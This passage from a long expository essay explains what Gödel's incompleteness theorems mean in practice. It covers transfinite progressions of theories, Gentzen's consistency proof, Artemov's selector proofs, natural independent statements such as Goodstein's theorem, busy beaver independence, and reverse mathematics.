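If PA is sound, every system in this sequence is sound, because each step adds a true statement. Pooling the axioms of all these systems gives a new system, PA_ω. A machine can recognise its axioms, since it can write out the statement Con(PAₙ) for any n. PA_ω is also consistent. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so a proof of 0 = 1 in PA_ω would already be a proof in one of the systems PAₙ, which is impossible because they are sound. Gödel's theorems therefore apply to PA_ω, so it does not prove Con(PA_ω). Adding that statement gives the next system, PA_{ω+1}.

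The labels are *ordinals*, which Georg Cantor introduced to continue counting past the whole numbers. The first infinite ordinal is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. ω·2 comes after all of those, and ω² and ω^ω come much later. Every ordinal after 0 either comes immediately after another ordinal or is the limit of an endless series of smaller ones. One adds a consistency statement at stages of the first kind and combines the axioms from all earlier stages at those of the second.

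None of these systems is complete, as long as a machine can recognise its axioms. But in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (Wolchover, 2026), the logician Rachael Alvir says that Gödel often discussed an infinite sequence of ever more powerful systems, in which every well-formulated mathematical question might have an answer at some stage. Alan Turing had studied this possibility for arithmetic in his doctoral thesis, which he published in 1939.

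### Turing's theorem and its catch

Turing proved that every true universal arithmetical statement is a theorem of some system at stage ω + 1, as Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) explain in *Feferman's completeness theorem*. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, for example, it can be proved in some system just past the first infinite stage. Turing's proof also shows why this result doesn't give us a method for settling the conjecture.

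At stage ω one has to describe infinitely many axioms with a finite program, and many different programs can do this. The consistency statement added at the next stage refers to the axioms through the program, so two programs that list the same axioms can give consistency statements that PA cannot prove equivalent.

To apply Turing's idea to Goldbach's conjecture, write a program L that produces a list of systems. At step n, L checks the first n even numbers greater than 2. If each of them is the sum of two primes, L puts PAₙ on its list. If L has found a counterexample, it instead lists the system U + Con(U), where U is the system one gets by pooling everything on L's own list. (L can refer to its own list by the same kind of device that lets a Gödel sentence refer to itself.)

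If Goldbach's conjecture is true, L never finds a counterexample and lists PA₀, PA₁, PA₂ and so on. U then has the same axioms as PA_ω, and U + Con(U) is a system at stage ω + 1. This system proves the conjecture as follows. Suppose there were a counterexample. Then U + Con(U) would be on L's list, so U would include Con(U) and therefore prove it. By Gödel's second theorem, U would be inconsistent. But Con(U) is an axiom of U + Con(U), so there is no counterexample.

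But anyone who relies on this proof needs a reason to believe Con(U). Trusting PA_ω is not enough, because knowing that U is PA_ω requires knowing that L never finds a counterexample, which is Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture were false, the same recipe would produce an inconsistent system, which would also prove the conjecture. Turing's theorem guarantees that the right description exists but gives no way to recognise it without already knowing whether the conjecture is true.

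Feferman extended the result to all arithmetical truths in 1962, using stronger axioms called *reflection principles*. The *local* reflection principle for a system F consists of the statement "if F proves A, then A" for every arithmetical sentence A. Con(F) follows from the case where A is 0 = 1. The *uniform* reflection principle does the same for formulas with a blank: "for every number n, if F proves A(n), then A(n)". This is more powerful because F may prove each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on without proving that A holds of every number. Someone who can show that F proves all these instances can use uniform reflection to conclude that A holds of every number.

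Turing conjectured that repeatedly adding local reflection would reach every arithmetical truth. Feferman refuted this, but proved that uniform reflection does reach them all, by stage ω^(ω^(ω+1)) at the latest. Pakhomov and colleagues worked out how far the process must go for different kinds of statement, allowing somewhat more general descriptions of the stages. For example, the statement that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2 has the form "for every n there is an m that passes a certain mechanical test together with n". All truths of this form appear by stage ω + 1, but some do not appear by stage ω. Truths with more alternations between "for every" and "there is" can take longer.

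Feferman's theorem has the same limitation as Turing's, since his proof also depends on specially made descriptions of the axioms. Pakhomov and colleagues call it a negative result in one respect, because it limits the use of the stage at which a statement first becomes provable as a measure of the statement's strength. This measure works only for natural descriptions of the stages. If any description is allowed, every arithmetical truth becomes provable before a fixed stage.

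Feferman also showed that one can choose a single path through the infinite stages along which uniform reflection proves every arithmetical truth. But *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) points out that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the arithmetical truths themselves, and that Feferman stressed how little his theorems therefore help anyone to know those truths. So the theorems don't show that people could answer every arithmetical question. One can prove any truth in a single step by adding it as an axiom, but one still needs a reason to accept that axiom.

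### Shorter proofs

New axioms can also shorten the proofs of theorems that the old axioms already prove. In 1936 Gödel announced a result about proof length, now called his *speed-up theorem*. He compared a system of arithmetic with a stronger one that also covers sets of numbers, then with one that also covers sets of such sets, and so on. He stated that at each step, infinitely many theorems of the weaker system have much shorter proofs in the stronger one. For example, some theorems have a proof of n lines in the stronger system but no proof of 2ⁿ lines or fewer in the weaker one. The same holds for any faster-growing function that a machine can compute.

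Gödel did not publish a full proof, but in 1971 Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski gave a short argument for a closely related result, in which a proof's length is its number of symbols. The result applies even to a single new axiom such as Con(PA). Suppose the saving had a computable limit f, so that any theorem of PA with a proof of n symbols in PA + Con(PA) also had a proof of at most f(n) symbols in PA. For any sentence B, consider "Con(PA) or B". The stronger system proves it almost immediately, since Con(PA) is an axiom. If PA also proves it, f limits the length of its shortest proof in PA. A machine could therefore find out whether PA proves "Con(PA) or B" by checking every string up to that length.

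But PA proves "Con(PA) or B" exactly when B follows from PA together with the negation of Con(PA), so the machine would decide which statements are theorems of PA + not-Con(PA). This is impossible, because that system is consistent and no consistent formal system that extends PA is decidable. So no such limit f exists.

A more concrete example is the statement that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than N symbols, where N is 10¹⁰⁰. PA + Con(PA) proves this in a few lines, using only enough symbols to write N down, which here is about a hundred. PA can also prove it by checking every string, since there are only finitely many, but that would take a number of steps exponential in N. According to Grobner's *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026), the Czech logician Pavel Pudlák found much shorter proofs in PA in 1986, with length polynomial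 in N. Pudlák also showed that the length of PA's proofs must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of N.

The theorem guarantees such shorter proofs for some statements, often artificial ones like this. It gives no reason to expect that a new axiom will shorten the proof of any particular theorem a mathematician cares about.

### Gentzen's proof that PA is consistent

Adding Con(PA) as an axiom will not persuade someone who doubts that PA is consistent. In the same year as Gödel's speed-up paper, the German logician Gerhard Gentzen published a proof of Con(PA). His proof does not conflict with Gödel's second theorem, because it uses a principle that PA cannot prove.

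The principle concerns the ordinals below ε₀, which is the limit of the sequence ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Each ordinal below ε₀ has a finite name built from ω and whole numbers, such as ω^ω + ω²·3 + 5, and a machine can compute which of two names stands for the larger ordinal. Gentzen in effect assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in PA. He then showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. If PA were inconsistent, repeating this would give an endless descending sequence of ordinals. But no such sequence exists, so PA is consistent.

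It is easy to see why descending sequences of small ordinals must end. Any step down from ω lands on a whole number, and only finitely many steps remain after that. A step down from ω·2 lands no higher than ω + k for some whole number k, and at most k more steps lead to ω or below. The same kind of reasoning continues up to ε₀, but it gets harder and harder to follow. It can be carried out in PA for each particular ordinal below ε₀, but not for all of them at once. If it could, PA would prove its own consistency, because the rest of Gentzen's proof uses only elementary arithmetic, which is weaker than PA.

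How much Gentzen's proof should reassure anyone is debatable. *From Boolean Valued Analysis to Quantum Set Theory* (2021) quotes Bourbaki, the pseudonym of a group of French mathematicians, who found its reasoning less convincing than the kind Hilbert had wanted and thought its value was essentially a matter of "personal psychology". Bourbaki also thought that similar proofs for the real numbers or for a good part of set theory would be important progress, and logicians have since found them. But few people are likely to doubt ordinary induction and still trust induction up to ε₀. Gentzen's proof is more useful as a measurement, because it shows exactly how far beyond PA one has to go to prove PA consistent.

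Gentzen's proof establishes Con(PA), which is only one of the truths that PA cannot prove. It does not make arithmetic complete, because PA with induction up to ε₀ added is still a formal system whose axioms a machine can recognise, so it has a Gödel sentence of its own.

### Does the second theorem exclude less than people think?

The logician Sergei Artemov has argued since 2019 that PA can prove its own consistency. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, accepts Gödel's proof but denies that Con(PA) is the right way to express PA's consistency. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), some structure satisfies all the axioms of PA but makes Con(PA) false. Besides 0, 1, 2 and so on, this structure contains infinitely large "non-standard" numbers, one of which serves as a code for a proof of 0 = 1. No real proof has such a code, because real proofs are finite. Artemov concludes that Con(PA)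 is a stronger claim than the consistency of PA.

Artemov replaces it with an infinite series of statements: 0 is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1, 1 is not the code of such a proof, and so on. PA proves each of these by a finite calculation. To prove the series as a whole, he asks for what he calls a *selector proof*, which consists of a program that finds, for each n, a proof in PA of the nth statement, and a single proof in PA that the program always succeeds.

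Roughly, his program takes a supposed proof d and finds out how complicated its formulas are. No arithmetical formula defines truth for the whole language of arithmetic, but for each level of complexity there is a formula that defines truth up to that level. Using the formula for d's level, PA can prove that every line of d is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, d cannot be a proof of it. These arguments don't combine into a proof of Con(PA) because more complicated proofs require stronger truth definitions.

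The system PA_ω gives a simpler example. Any proof in PA_ω is a proof in some PAₙ, and Con(PAₙ) is an axiom of PA_ω. So PA_ω can prove, for each of its proofs individually, that the proof does not end in 0 = 1.

The main dispute is whether this amounts to proving consistency. PA proves that for every n, the program finds a proof *in PA* that n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1. To conclude that no n is such a code, one must also assume that what PA proves about n is true. That is an instance of uniform reflection for PA, which PA does not prove. Artemov replies that PA can prove the conclusion for each particular n. This is correct, but PA could already prove each of those statements by calculation.

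*Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (Richard Kimberly Heck, 2019) considers the claim that a system proves, for each n, that n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in that system. Proving this claim does not show that the system is consistent, because a weak theory of arithmetic proves it even about PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. If n is not such a code, a calculation confirms it. If n is such a code, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including the statement that n is not one. Artemov replied that Heck had misread him, and that he had discussed this notion only to reject it.

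But selector proofs face the same difficulty. Grobner turned the same two cases into an explicit program that gives a selector proof for *every* formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic, consistent or not. Artemov acknowledges that such programs exist but excludes them by requiring that the program come from a genuine informal proof of consistency. He points out that the usual reading of Gödel also needs an informal judgement, to exclude Rosser's consistency formula. That is a fair reply, but it means that the informal proof, rather than the selector proof, has to show that the system is consistent.

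Artemov's argument about non-standard numbers also seems to prove too much. The formula for Goldbach's conjecture ranges over non-standard numbers in the same way, yet nobody thinks it is too strong to express the conjecture. In the ordinary whole numbers, Con(PA) is true exactly when no finite proof in PA ends in 0 = 1.

Chow (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, doubted that Artemov had found any new philosophical insight, because logicians had long known similar facts. For instance, set theory proves the consistency of any finite collection of its own axioms. Grobner is more sympathetic. He thinks selector proofs are stronger than checking instances one by one but weaker than reflection, and that Gödel's second theorem applies to the gap between a selector proof and Con(F).

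Selector proofs do not achieve Hilbert's goal of justifying strong systems by weak means. Artemov reports that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), or of any system that contains it. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, found that PA does have selector proofs of consistency for some systems slightly stronger than itself, and treats selector proofs mainly as a technical tool. A mathematician who wants to use Con(PA) still has to add it as an axiom.

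### What justifies a new axiom?

Consistency statements and reflection principles are easy to justify as new axioms, since anyone who accepts a system as true already has a reason to accept them. An axiom that brings in a new idea is harder to justify.

Gödel thought that people could find new axioms by understanding their concepts better. In *The modern development of the foundations of mathematics* (1961), he wrote that axioms which do not follow from the old ones "again and again become evident". He hoped to make this process systematic using Edmund Husserl's phenomenology, which directs attention to what people do when they use a concept. He compared the result to the change in a child who first learns to use words or to follow a logical inference. He argued that his own theorems do not rule out the possibility that people can answer every clear yes-or-no question in mathematics this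 way.

He had proposed a second test in a 1947 essay on Cantor's set theory. Mathematicians could accept an axiom for its consequences, much as physicists accept a theory, even if the axiom is not evident in itself. The best consequences would be ones that mathematicians can also prove without the axiom, but only with much more effort. Speed-up matters here because it guarantees that stronger systems have checkable consequences of this kind.

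Logicians have applied both tests to *large cardinal axioms*, which are statements that certain enormous infinite sets exist. One of the weakest is that there is an *inaccessible cardinal*, an uncountable size so large that the operations of ZFC never lead to it from smaller sizes. If one exists, the sets built up before that point form a miniature universe in which all the axioms of ZFC hold. The axiom therefore implies Con(ZFC), the statement that ZFC is consistent, and with it new facts about whole numbers, but it comes from an idea about sets rather than from coding proofs.

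Some stronger large cardinal axioms do well on the test of consequences. In the 1980s Donald Martin and John Steel showed that these axioms settle many old questions about sets of real numbers with reasonably simple definitions, such as whether every such set has a well-defined length. ZFC alone does not settle these questions. But the known large cardinal axioms do not settle the continuum hypothesis, Cantor's conjecture about how many real numbers there are.

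Intuition about very large sets can also go wrong. In 1971 Kenneth Kunen proved that a large cardinal axiom proposed by William Reinhardt contradicts ZFC. An inconsistent axiom would imply every result anyone hoped for, so a good record so far does not prove that an axiom is safe. The philosopher Panu Raatikainen, whom Wolchover also interviewed, concludes that mathematical knowledge ranges gradually from facts beyond doubt to increasingly uncertain hypotheses.

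Some people draw the more radical conclusion that if one acceptable axiom makes a statement provable and another makes its negation provable, the statement may have no determinate truth value, and mathematicians are free to choose. Alvir disagrees, at least about the continuum hypothesis. She thinks the failure to settle it so far is very little evidence that it can't be settled, since mathematicians often solve problems by inventing radically new techniques. Fallis (2004), in *Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility*, likewise expected that mathematicians would probably decide such questions on purely mathematical grounds. Feferman (2006), in *The nature and significance of Gödel's incompleteness theorems*, agreed with Dyson that there is a "never ending need for new axioms", but saw no generally accepted answer about which ones to adopt.

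The case for indeterminacy is much weaker for whole numbers than for infinite sets. PA + Con(PA) and PA + not-Con(PA) are both consistent, but the second proves the false statement that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. Anyone who thinks we are free to choose between these two systems would have to say that we are also free to choose whether a given program ever stops.

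## How often does incompleteness affect the problems mathematicians work on?

Most mathematicians never have to choose a new axiom. They work informally, with principles that ZFC covers, and hardly ever refer to a formal system. In *The impact of the incompleteness theorems on mathematics*, an article for the 2006 centenary of Gödel's birth, Feferman called the relevance of Gödel's theorems to mathematics outside logic "very much unsubstantiated", though he found the attempts to establish it tantalizing.

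Whether incompleteness causes problems in practice depends on the system. If PA can neither prove nor refute a statement, mathematicians may still be able to prove it with the stronger tools they use every day, but those tools are not enough if ZFC can't settle it either.

### Undecidable equations

Nobody had wondered about the Gödel sentence of PA before Gödel constructed it. Feferman compares this to Cantor's proof that some real numbers are transcendental, meaning they are not solutions of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Cantor's proof did not show that π is transcendental. Gödel likewise showed that undecidable statements exist, but not that any question people were already asking is undecidable.

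Gödel sentences can be made to look more like ordinary mathematics. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that every universal arithmetical statement is equivalent to the claim that a certain polynomial equation has no whole-number solution. So for both PA and ZFC, there is an equation that has no such solution, though the system can't prove this.

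Number theorists study equations of this kind, but usually ones with few unknowns and low degree. The known constructions of undecidable equations need 58 unknowns if the degree is 4, and a degree of about 10⁴⁵ if there are only nine unknowns. The American logician Harvey Friedman, who gives these figures in *My Forty Years on His Shoulders* (2006), had never seen such an equation written out in full on a small piece of paper. The logician Angus Macintyre objects that these equations have no visible structure and so no special interest. He wrote *The Impact of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems on Mathematics* (2011) partly to oppose what he calls a "cult of impotence" around Gödel.

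### Goodstein's sequences

Logicians have therefore looked for undecidable statements that a mathematician might come across naturally. One of the simplest is a theorem about whole numbers that the English mathematician Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944.

Take a number and write it as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. For example, 4 is 2² and 19 is 2^(2²) + 2 + 1. To get the next term, change every 2 into a 3 and subtract 1. Then write the result in base 3, change every 3 into a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. The sequence stops if it reaches 0.

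The sequence starts from 3, which is 2 + 1 in base 2. The first step changes the 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1, giving 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. The next step changes this 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1, giving 4 − 1 = 3. In base 4 the number 3 is a single digit, so changing the base no longer affects it, and each later step only subtracts 1. The full sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0.

The sequence from 4 begins very differently:

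| Base | Term | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |
| 7 | 109 | 2·7² + 7 + 4 | ω²·2 + ω + 4 |

This sequence also reaches 0, and one can work out when. At base 5 the last digit is 0, so the next subtraction has to borrow, which leaves a last digit of 5 at base 6. That digit falls by one at each step and reaches 0 at base 11. The next time the subtraction borrows, it leaves a last digit of 11, which reaches 0 at base 23. The last digit reaches 0 when the base is one less than a number in the doubling sequence 6, 12, 24 and so on.

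At base 23 the term is 2·23². The next step breaks up one of the two squares, and the lower terms this leaves take 24 doublings to use up. The base is then 24·2²⁴ − 1 (402,653,183), and the term is the square of that base. This last square takes another 402,653,184 doublings to use up. The sequence reaches 0 at base 3·2^402,653,211 − 1, a number with more than 121 million digits.

Goodstein's theorem is that the sequence reaches 0 from *every* starting number. The proof replaces the base with ω, which turns each term into an ordinal below ε₀, shown in the last column of the table. Changing the base from 3 to 4 doesn't change this ordinal, since ω replaces either one, but subtracting 1 makes it smaller. An endless Goodstein sequence would therefore produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible.

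### Why PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem

PA can prove that the sequence from any particular number ends, since a long enough calculation would show it. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that the sequence ends for every starting number.

Gentzen's consistency proof helps explain this. It works even if one assumes only that every descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀ that a certain simple kind of program can produce must end. One can slow down any such sequence and turn it into a Goodstein sequence. If PA proved that all Goodstein sequences end, it would therefore prove Con(PA), which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

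PA with induction up to ε₀ added proves Goodstein's theorem, but adding only Con(PA) is not enough. The lengths of Goodstein sequences grow faster than the running time of any program that PA can prove stops on every input. Adding true universal arithmetical statements, such as Con(PA), does not change this.

Goodstein proved his theorem without difficulty because he did not restrict himself to PA. The theorem shows that PA is weaker than ordinary mathematics, but not that there are problems ordinary mathematics cannot settle.

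### Colourings, trees and graphs

In 1977, five years before Kirby and Paris's result, Paris and Leo Harrington published an example from combinatorics, a variation on Frank Ramsey's finite theorem. A simple case of Ramsey's theorem is that any six people include three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. The general theorem covers any group size n, number of colours r and target k. If m is large enough, then however one colours the n-element subsets of {1, …, m} with r colours, some subset H of {1, …, m} with at least k members has all its n-element subsets in one colour.

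Paris and Harrington added the condition that the number of members in H must be at least as large as its smallest member. The set {3, 7, 12, 20} satisfies this, since it has four members and the smallest is 3, but {5, 8, 9, 11} does not. PA proves Ramsey's finite theorem but not the version with the extra condition, although that version follows easily from Ramsey's theorem about infinite sets. As Feferman explains, the version with the extra condition implies Con(PA). It even implies that PA is *1-consistent*, meaning that whenever PA proves that some number passes a mechanical test, such a number really exists.

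The Paris–Harrington statement has the form "for every number there is another that passes a mechanical test". Feferman knew of no unprovable statement of this form that anyone had already conjectured. Logicians had made examples like Paris–Harrington by modifying known theorems until they became unprovable.

Two theorems about infinite sequences come closer to answering his complaint, because mathematicians conjectured and proved them for their own sake. Joseph Kruskal proved in 1960 that in any infinite sequence of finite trees (branching diagrams without loops), some tree fits inside a later one. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved a similar result, the *graph minor theorem*, for graphs, which are networks of points and lines. In any infinite sequence of finite graphs, some graph can be obtained from a later one by deleting points and lines and shrinking lines to points.

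Friedman showed that Kruskal's theorem cannot be proved in a system that is stronger than PA but avoids the kind of circular definition Weyl objected to. With Robertson and Seymour, he showed that the graph minor theorem needs even stronger axioms. Someone who had accepted Weyl's 1918 restrictions could not have proved either theorem, but Kruskal, Robertson and Seymour used ordinary mathematics, which has no such restrictions.

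Friedman also found that this kind of unprovability can affect the length of proofs about finite objects. In one example, each point of a tree carries one of three labels, and the first tree in a sequence has at most one point, the second at most two, and so on. If the sequence is long enough, some tree fits inside a later one with matching labels. The system without circular definitions can prove this, but every such proof has at least 2^(2^(2^…)) symbols, where the tower contains 1,000 twos.

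### The continuum hypothesis

The continuum hypothesis is the best-known statement that ZFC leaves open. Cantor had shown that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, since no endless list can include every real number. He conjectured that no set has a size in between, so every infinite set of real numbers can be paired off with either the whole numbers or all the real numbers. Hilbert put this question first on his list of problems in 1900. The Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026) reviews what has become of that list.

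In 1938 Gödel showed that ZFC cannot refute the continuum hypothesis, if ZFC is consistent. He considered only sets that can be defined in stages from sets already defined, and showed that they satisfy both the axioms of ZFC and the continuum hypothesis. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that ZFC cannot prove the hypothesis either. He invented *forcing*, a method that adds new sets to a collection that satisfies ZFC while keeping the axioms true. He used it to add enough new real numbers to create a size between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers.

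Neither proof uses a Gödel sentence. Because the continuum hypothesis is not a universal arithmetical statement, we cannot infer from its undecidability whether it is true.

The undecidability also affects other parts of mathematics. Irving Kaplansky conjectured that certain structure-preserving maps in analysis are always continuous. H. G. Dales and Jean Esterle independently refuted this assuming the continuum hypothesis, and Robert Solovay showed that ZFC alone does not refute it. But, as Friedman notes, a discontinuous map of this kind is pathological. The continuum hypothesis is about arbitrary sets of real numbers, whereas the sets in most mathematics are much simpler. Mathematicians can therefore, with some justification, regard the problem as belonging to set theory.

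### Friedman's search for finite examples

By 2006 Friedman had spent forty years looking for statements that are just as far beyond ZFC but concern more concrete objects. In one family of statements, f and g are functions that turn lists of whole numbers into whole numbers and grow at a roughly linear rate. Friedman asks whether there are always infinite sets of whole numbers A, B and C that satisfy two conditions. The most interesting statement in the family uses these two:

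- A ∪ fA ⊆ C ∪ gB
- A ∪ fB ⊆ C ∪ gC

Here fA is the set of values that f takes on lists of numbers from A, ∪ combines two sets that must have no members in common, and ⊆ means the set on the left lies inside the one on the right. Putting A, B or C in each of the eight places gives 3⁸, or 6,561, statements. A very weak system proves or disproves all but 12 of them. Those 12 are all the statement above with the letters renamed or the conditions swapped. ZFC does not prove this statement, but it follows from the existence of *Mahlo cardinals*, which are much larger than inaccessible ones.

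Friedman also found universal arithmetical statements that need large cardinals. One is about finite sets of lists of fractions, with an explicit limit on the numerators and denominators, so a machine could check any single case. It is equivalent to the consistency of ZFC together with certain axioms for cardinals larger than Mahlo's.

Feferman thought it begged the question to say that such examples show a need for large cardinals. To prove them, one only has to assume that the large cardinal axioms are consistent, or 1-consistent, and one can believe that without believing that such enormous sets exist. This is correct, but ZFC cannot prove that these axioms are consistent, so Friedman's examples do show that there are concrete statements ZFC cannot prove. A weakness of the examples is that mathematicians were not asking about these statements before Friedman. He acknowledged in 2006 that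 his results were still "very limited in scope".

### Where ignorance turns into unprovability

The *busy beaver* function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, offers another way to look for the limits of ZFC. It covers every program of a given size, whether or not anyone finds it interesting. The programs are Turing machines that have n states (two instructions per state), use only the symbols 0 and 1, and start on a tape full of zeros. Some of these machines run forever, and BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the others takes before stopping.

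Anyone who knew BB(n) could tell which n-state machines run forever by running each one for BB(n) steps and seeing which are still going. A program that computed BB(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. People can still find individual values, and the first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Radó called the search for the fourth "entirely hopeless" in 1963, and Allen Brady, who later found it, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the fifth.

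An online group, mostly people outside universities, proved in 2024 that BB(5) is 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which had to cover 181,385,789 machines. The group wrote programs that recognise common reasons why a machine never stops, such as a repeating pattern on the tape. These programs handled all but 13 of the machines that run forever, and each of the 13 needed its own proof. One of them behaves chaotically for more than 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop. The proof assistant Coq checked the whole argument, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that contributors completed a second version in Lean in July 2026.

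Six states are much harder. One six-state machine, nicknamed Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down when the result is not whole, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It stops only if, at some point, more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones have appeared. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, the machine will almost certainly never stop, but nobody has proved that it won't. Blanchard and colleagues predict, partly as a joke about earlier predictions, that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6).

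The question about Antihydra is unsolved, but nobody has shown that ZFC leaves it open. For larger machines, one can show unprovability. One can write a machine that goes through all proofs in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and stops if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. Suppose this machine has n states and ZFC proved the value of BB(n). ZFC could then prove that the machine is still running after that many steps and so never stops, which means that ZF is consistent. Gödel showed by elementary means that ZFC is consistent if ZF is, so ZFC would prove its own consistency, which his second incompleteness theorem rules out. The same argument shows that ZFC can't prove *any* upper bound on BB(n).

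Researchers have tried to make such machines as small as possible. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built the first explicit example, which had 7,910 states and relied on one of Friedman's statements. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the smaller machines found since. Stefan O'Rear reached 748 states in 2016, and Andrew Wade reached 432 in August 2025. Four successively smaller machines followed within eleven days in October 2026, with 335, 254, 230 and 215 states. AI systems helped find or check the last three. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine on 21 October.

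If ZFC is consistent, it therefore cannot settle BB(n) for any n ≥ 215. It can settle BB(5), so the first value it cannot settle is somewhere from BB(6) to BB(215). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectures that ZFC cannot settle BB(20) and that PA cannot settle BB(10).

However, the number of states is a poor guide to how hard a question is. According to Blanchard and colleagues, a 25-state machine can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and a 744-state machine can search for one to the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The second machine is more than three times the size of Reshetnikov's, but we know it never stops because the Riemann hypothesis was proved in November 2026. ZFC's failure to settle BB(215) means only that it fails on some machine of that size.

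### How much do ordinary theorems need?

ZFC is far stronger than most known theorems require. In a 1951 lecture that Feferman quotes, Gödel estimated that 99.9% of the mathematics of his day used only the first three levels of an endless hierarchy of axioms for sets. Later research suggests that two levels are enough for most of it. The second level is *second-order arithmetic*, which deals with whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. One can code a real number as a set of whole numbers, so this system covers much of analysis.

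*Reverse mathematics*, which Friedman founded in the 1970s and Stephen Simpson developed, identifies more exactly which axioms a theorem needs. Mathematicians ordinarily prove a theorem from axioms. In reverse mathematics, they also try to prove the axioms from the theorem, working in a weak base system. If both proofs succeed, the theorem needs exactly those axioms.

The base system guarantees the existence of roughly only those sets of whole numbers whose members a machine can recognise. It does not prove, for example, that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a least upper bound. Over the base system, this theorem is equivalent to the existence of every set of whole numbers that can be defined in the language of arithmetic. Adding the theorem as an axiom gives a system that proves exactly the same statements about whole numbers as PA.

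Many standard theorems are equivalent to one of five systems, all weaker than full second-order arithmetic. The graph minor theorem is a rare exception that cannot be proved even in the strongest of the five. Feferman conjectured that a system no stronger than PA suffices for all the mathematics that scientists currently use, and he verified this for much of that mathematics.

Friedman, who is best known for statements that need very strong axioms, has also conjectured that a tiny fragment of PA called *exponential function arithmetic* is enough to prove Fermat's last theorem. Andrew Wiles's proof in the 1990s used very abstract geometry, some of which mathematicians usually set up with large infinite collections. The fragment has addition, multiplication and powers, but it allows induction only for properties that one can check by a search of limited size. It cannot even prove that for every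 n there is a tower of n twos. In 1999 Friedman suggested that the same fragment proves every theorem about finite objects in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

Macintyre agrees that Wiles did not need the large collections. He is confident that the proof can be carried out in PA and outlines how one might rewrite it, which he warns would be a lot of work. But he sees little evidence that Friedman's much weaker system would suffice. In 2006, Feferman was more cautious about PA and saw no evidence either way.

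### Three forecasts

Friedman's two kinds of conjecture are compatible, because one concerns the mathematics people have done so far and the other the mathematics they could do. He expects every substantial theorem to belong to a natural finite family of statements, some of which ZFC cannot settle, as happened with one of his 6,561 statements. He believes that incompleteness is "everywhere", and that mathematicians who think they are immune to it have seen only the first century or so of professional mathematics. His forecast covers the next thousand years or more, so it is hard to test now.

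Macintyre is much more sceptical. Number theory had made spectacular progress in the preceding 35 years, and he saw no sign that incompleteness had held it back. He compares the undecidable problems of group theory to monsters that live far from current research. He also argues from an unsolved problem. Nobody has found a procedure that decides whether any given polynomial equation in two unknowns has a whole-number solution, but a large body of theory and numerical evidence implies that one exists. If there were none, that would contradict conjectures that number theorists have good reason to believe.

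Feferman's position lies between these two. He thought most progress needs no new axioms, but he wanted logicians to keep looking for exceptions. On the evidence available in 2006, he seems to have been right. Incompleteness had changed set theory completely and affected a few questions in analysis, but it had hardly affected number theory.

### Does the success of 2026 settle the matter?

At first sight, the problems solved since then also support Macintyre. *Incompleteness ex machina*, written 88 years after Gödel's paper, still lists the Riemann hypothesis among the major problems that might be undecidable. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counts a proof of the hypothesis among dozens of solutions to open problems that AI systems found, or helped people find, within a few months. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that a counterexample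 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses, in July 2026. No famous problem settled in 2025 or 2026 seems to have turned out to be undecidable in ZFC.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a list of solved problems leaves out the ones nobody could solve. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer note in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them. Some of the rest may be undecidable in ZFC, or they may all just be difficult.

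Universal arithmetical statements introduce a further bias. If someone showed that ZFC leaves Goldbach's conjecture undecided, this would also show that the conjecture is true. Newspapers would report the result as a proof of the conjecture, and only logicians would care much that the proof went beyond ZFC. Until then, mathematicians could not tell whether the conjecture was undecidable or just hard.

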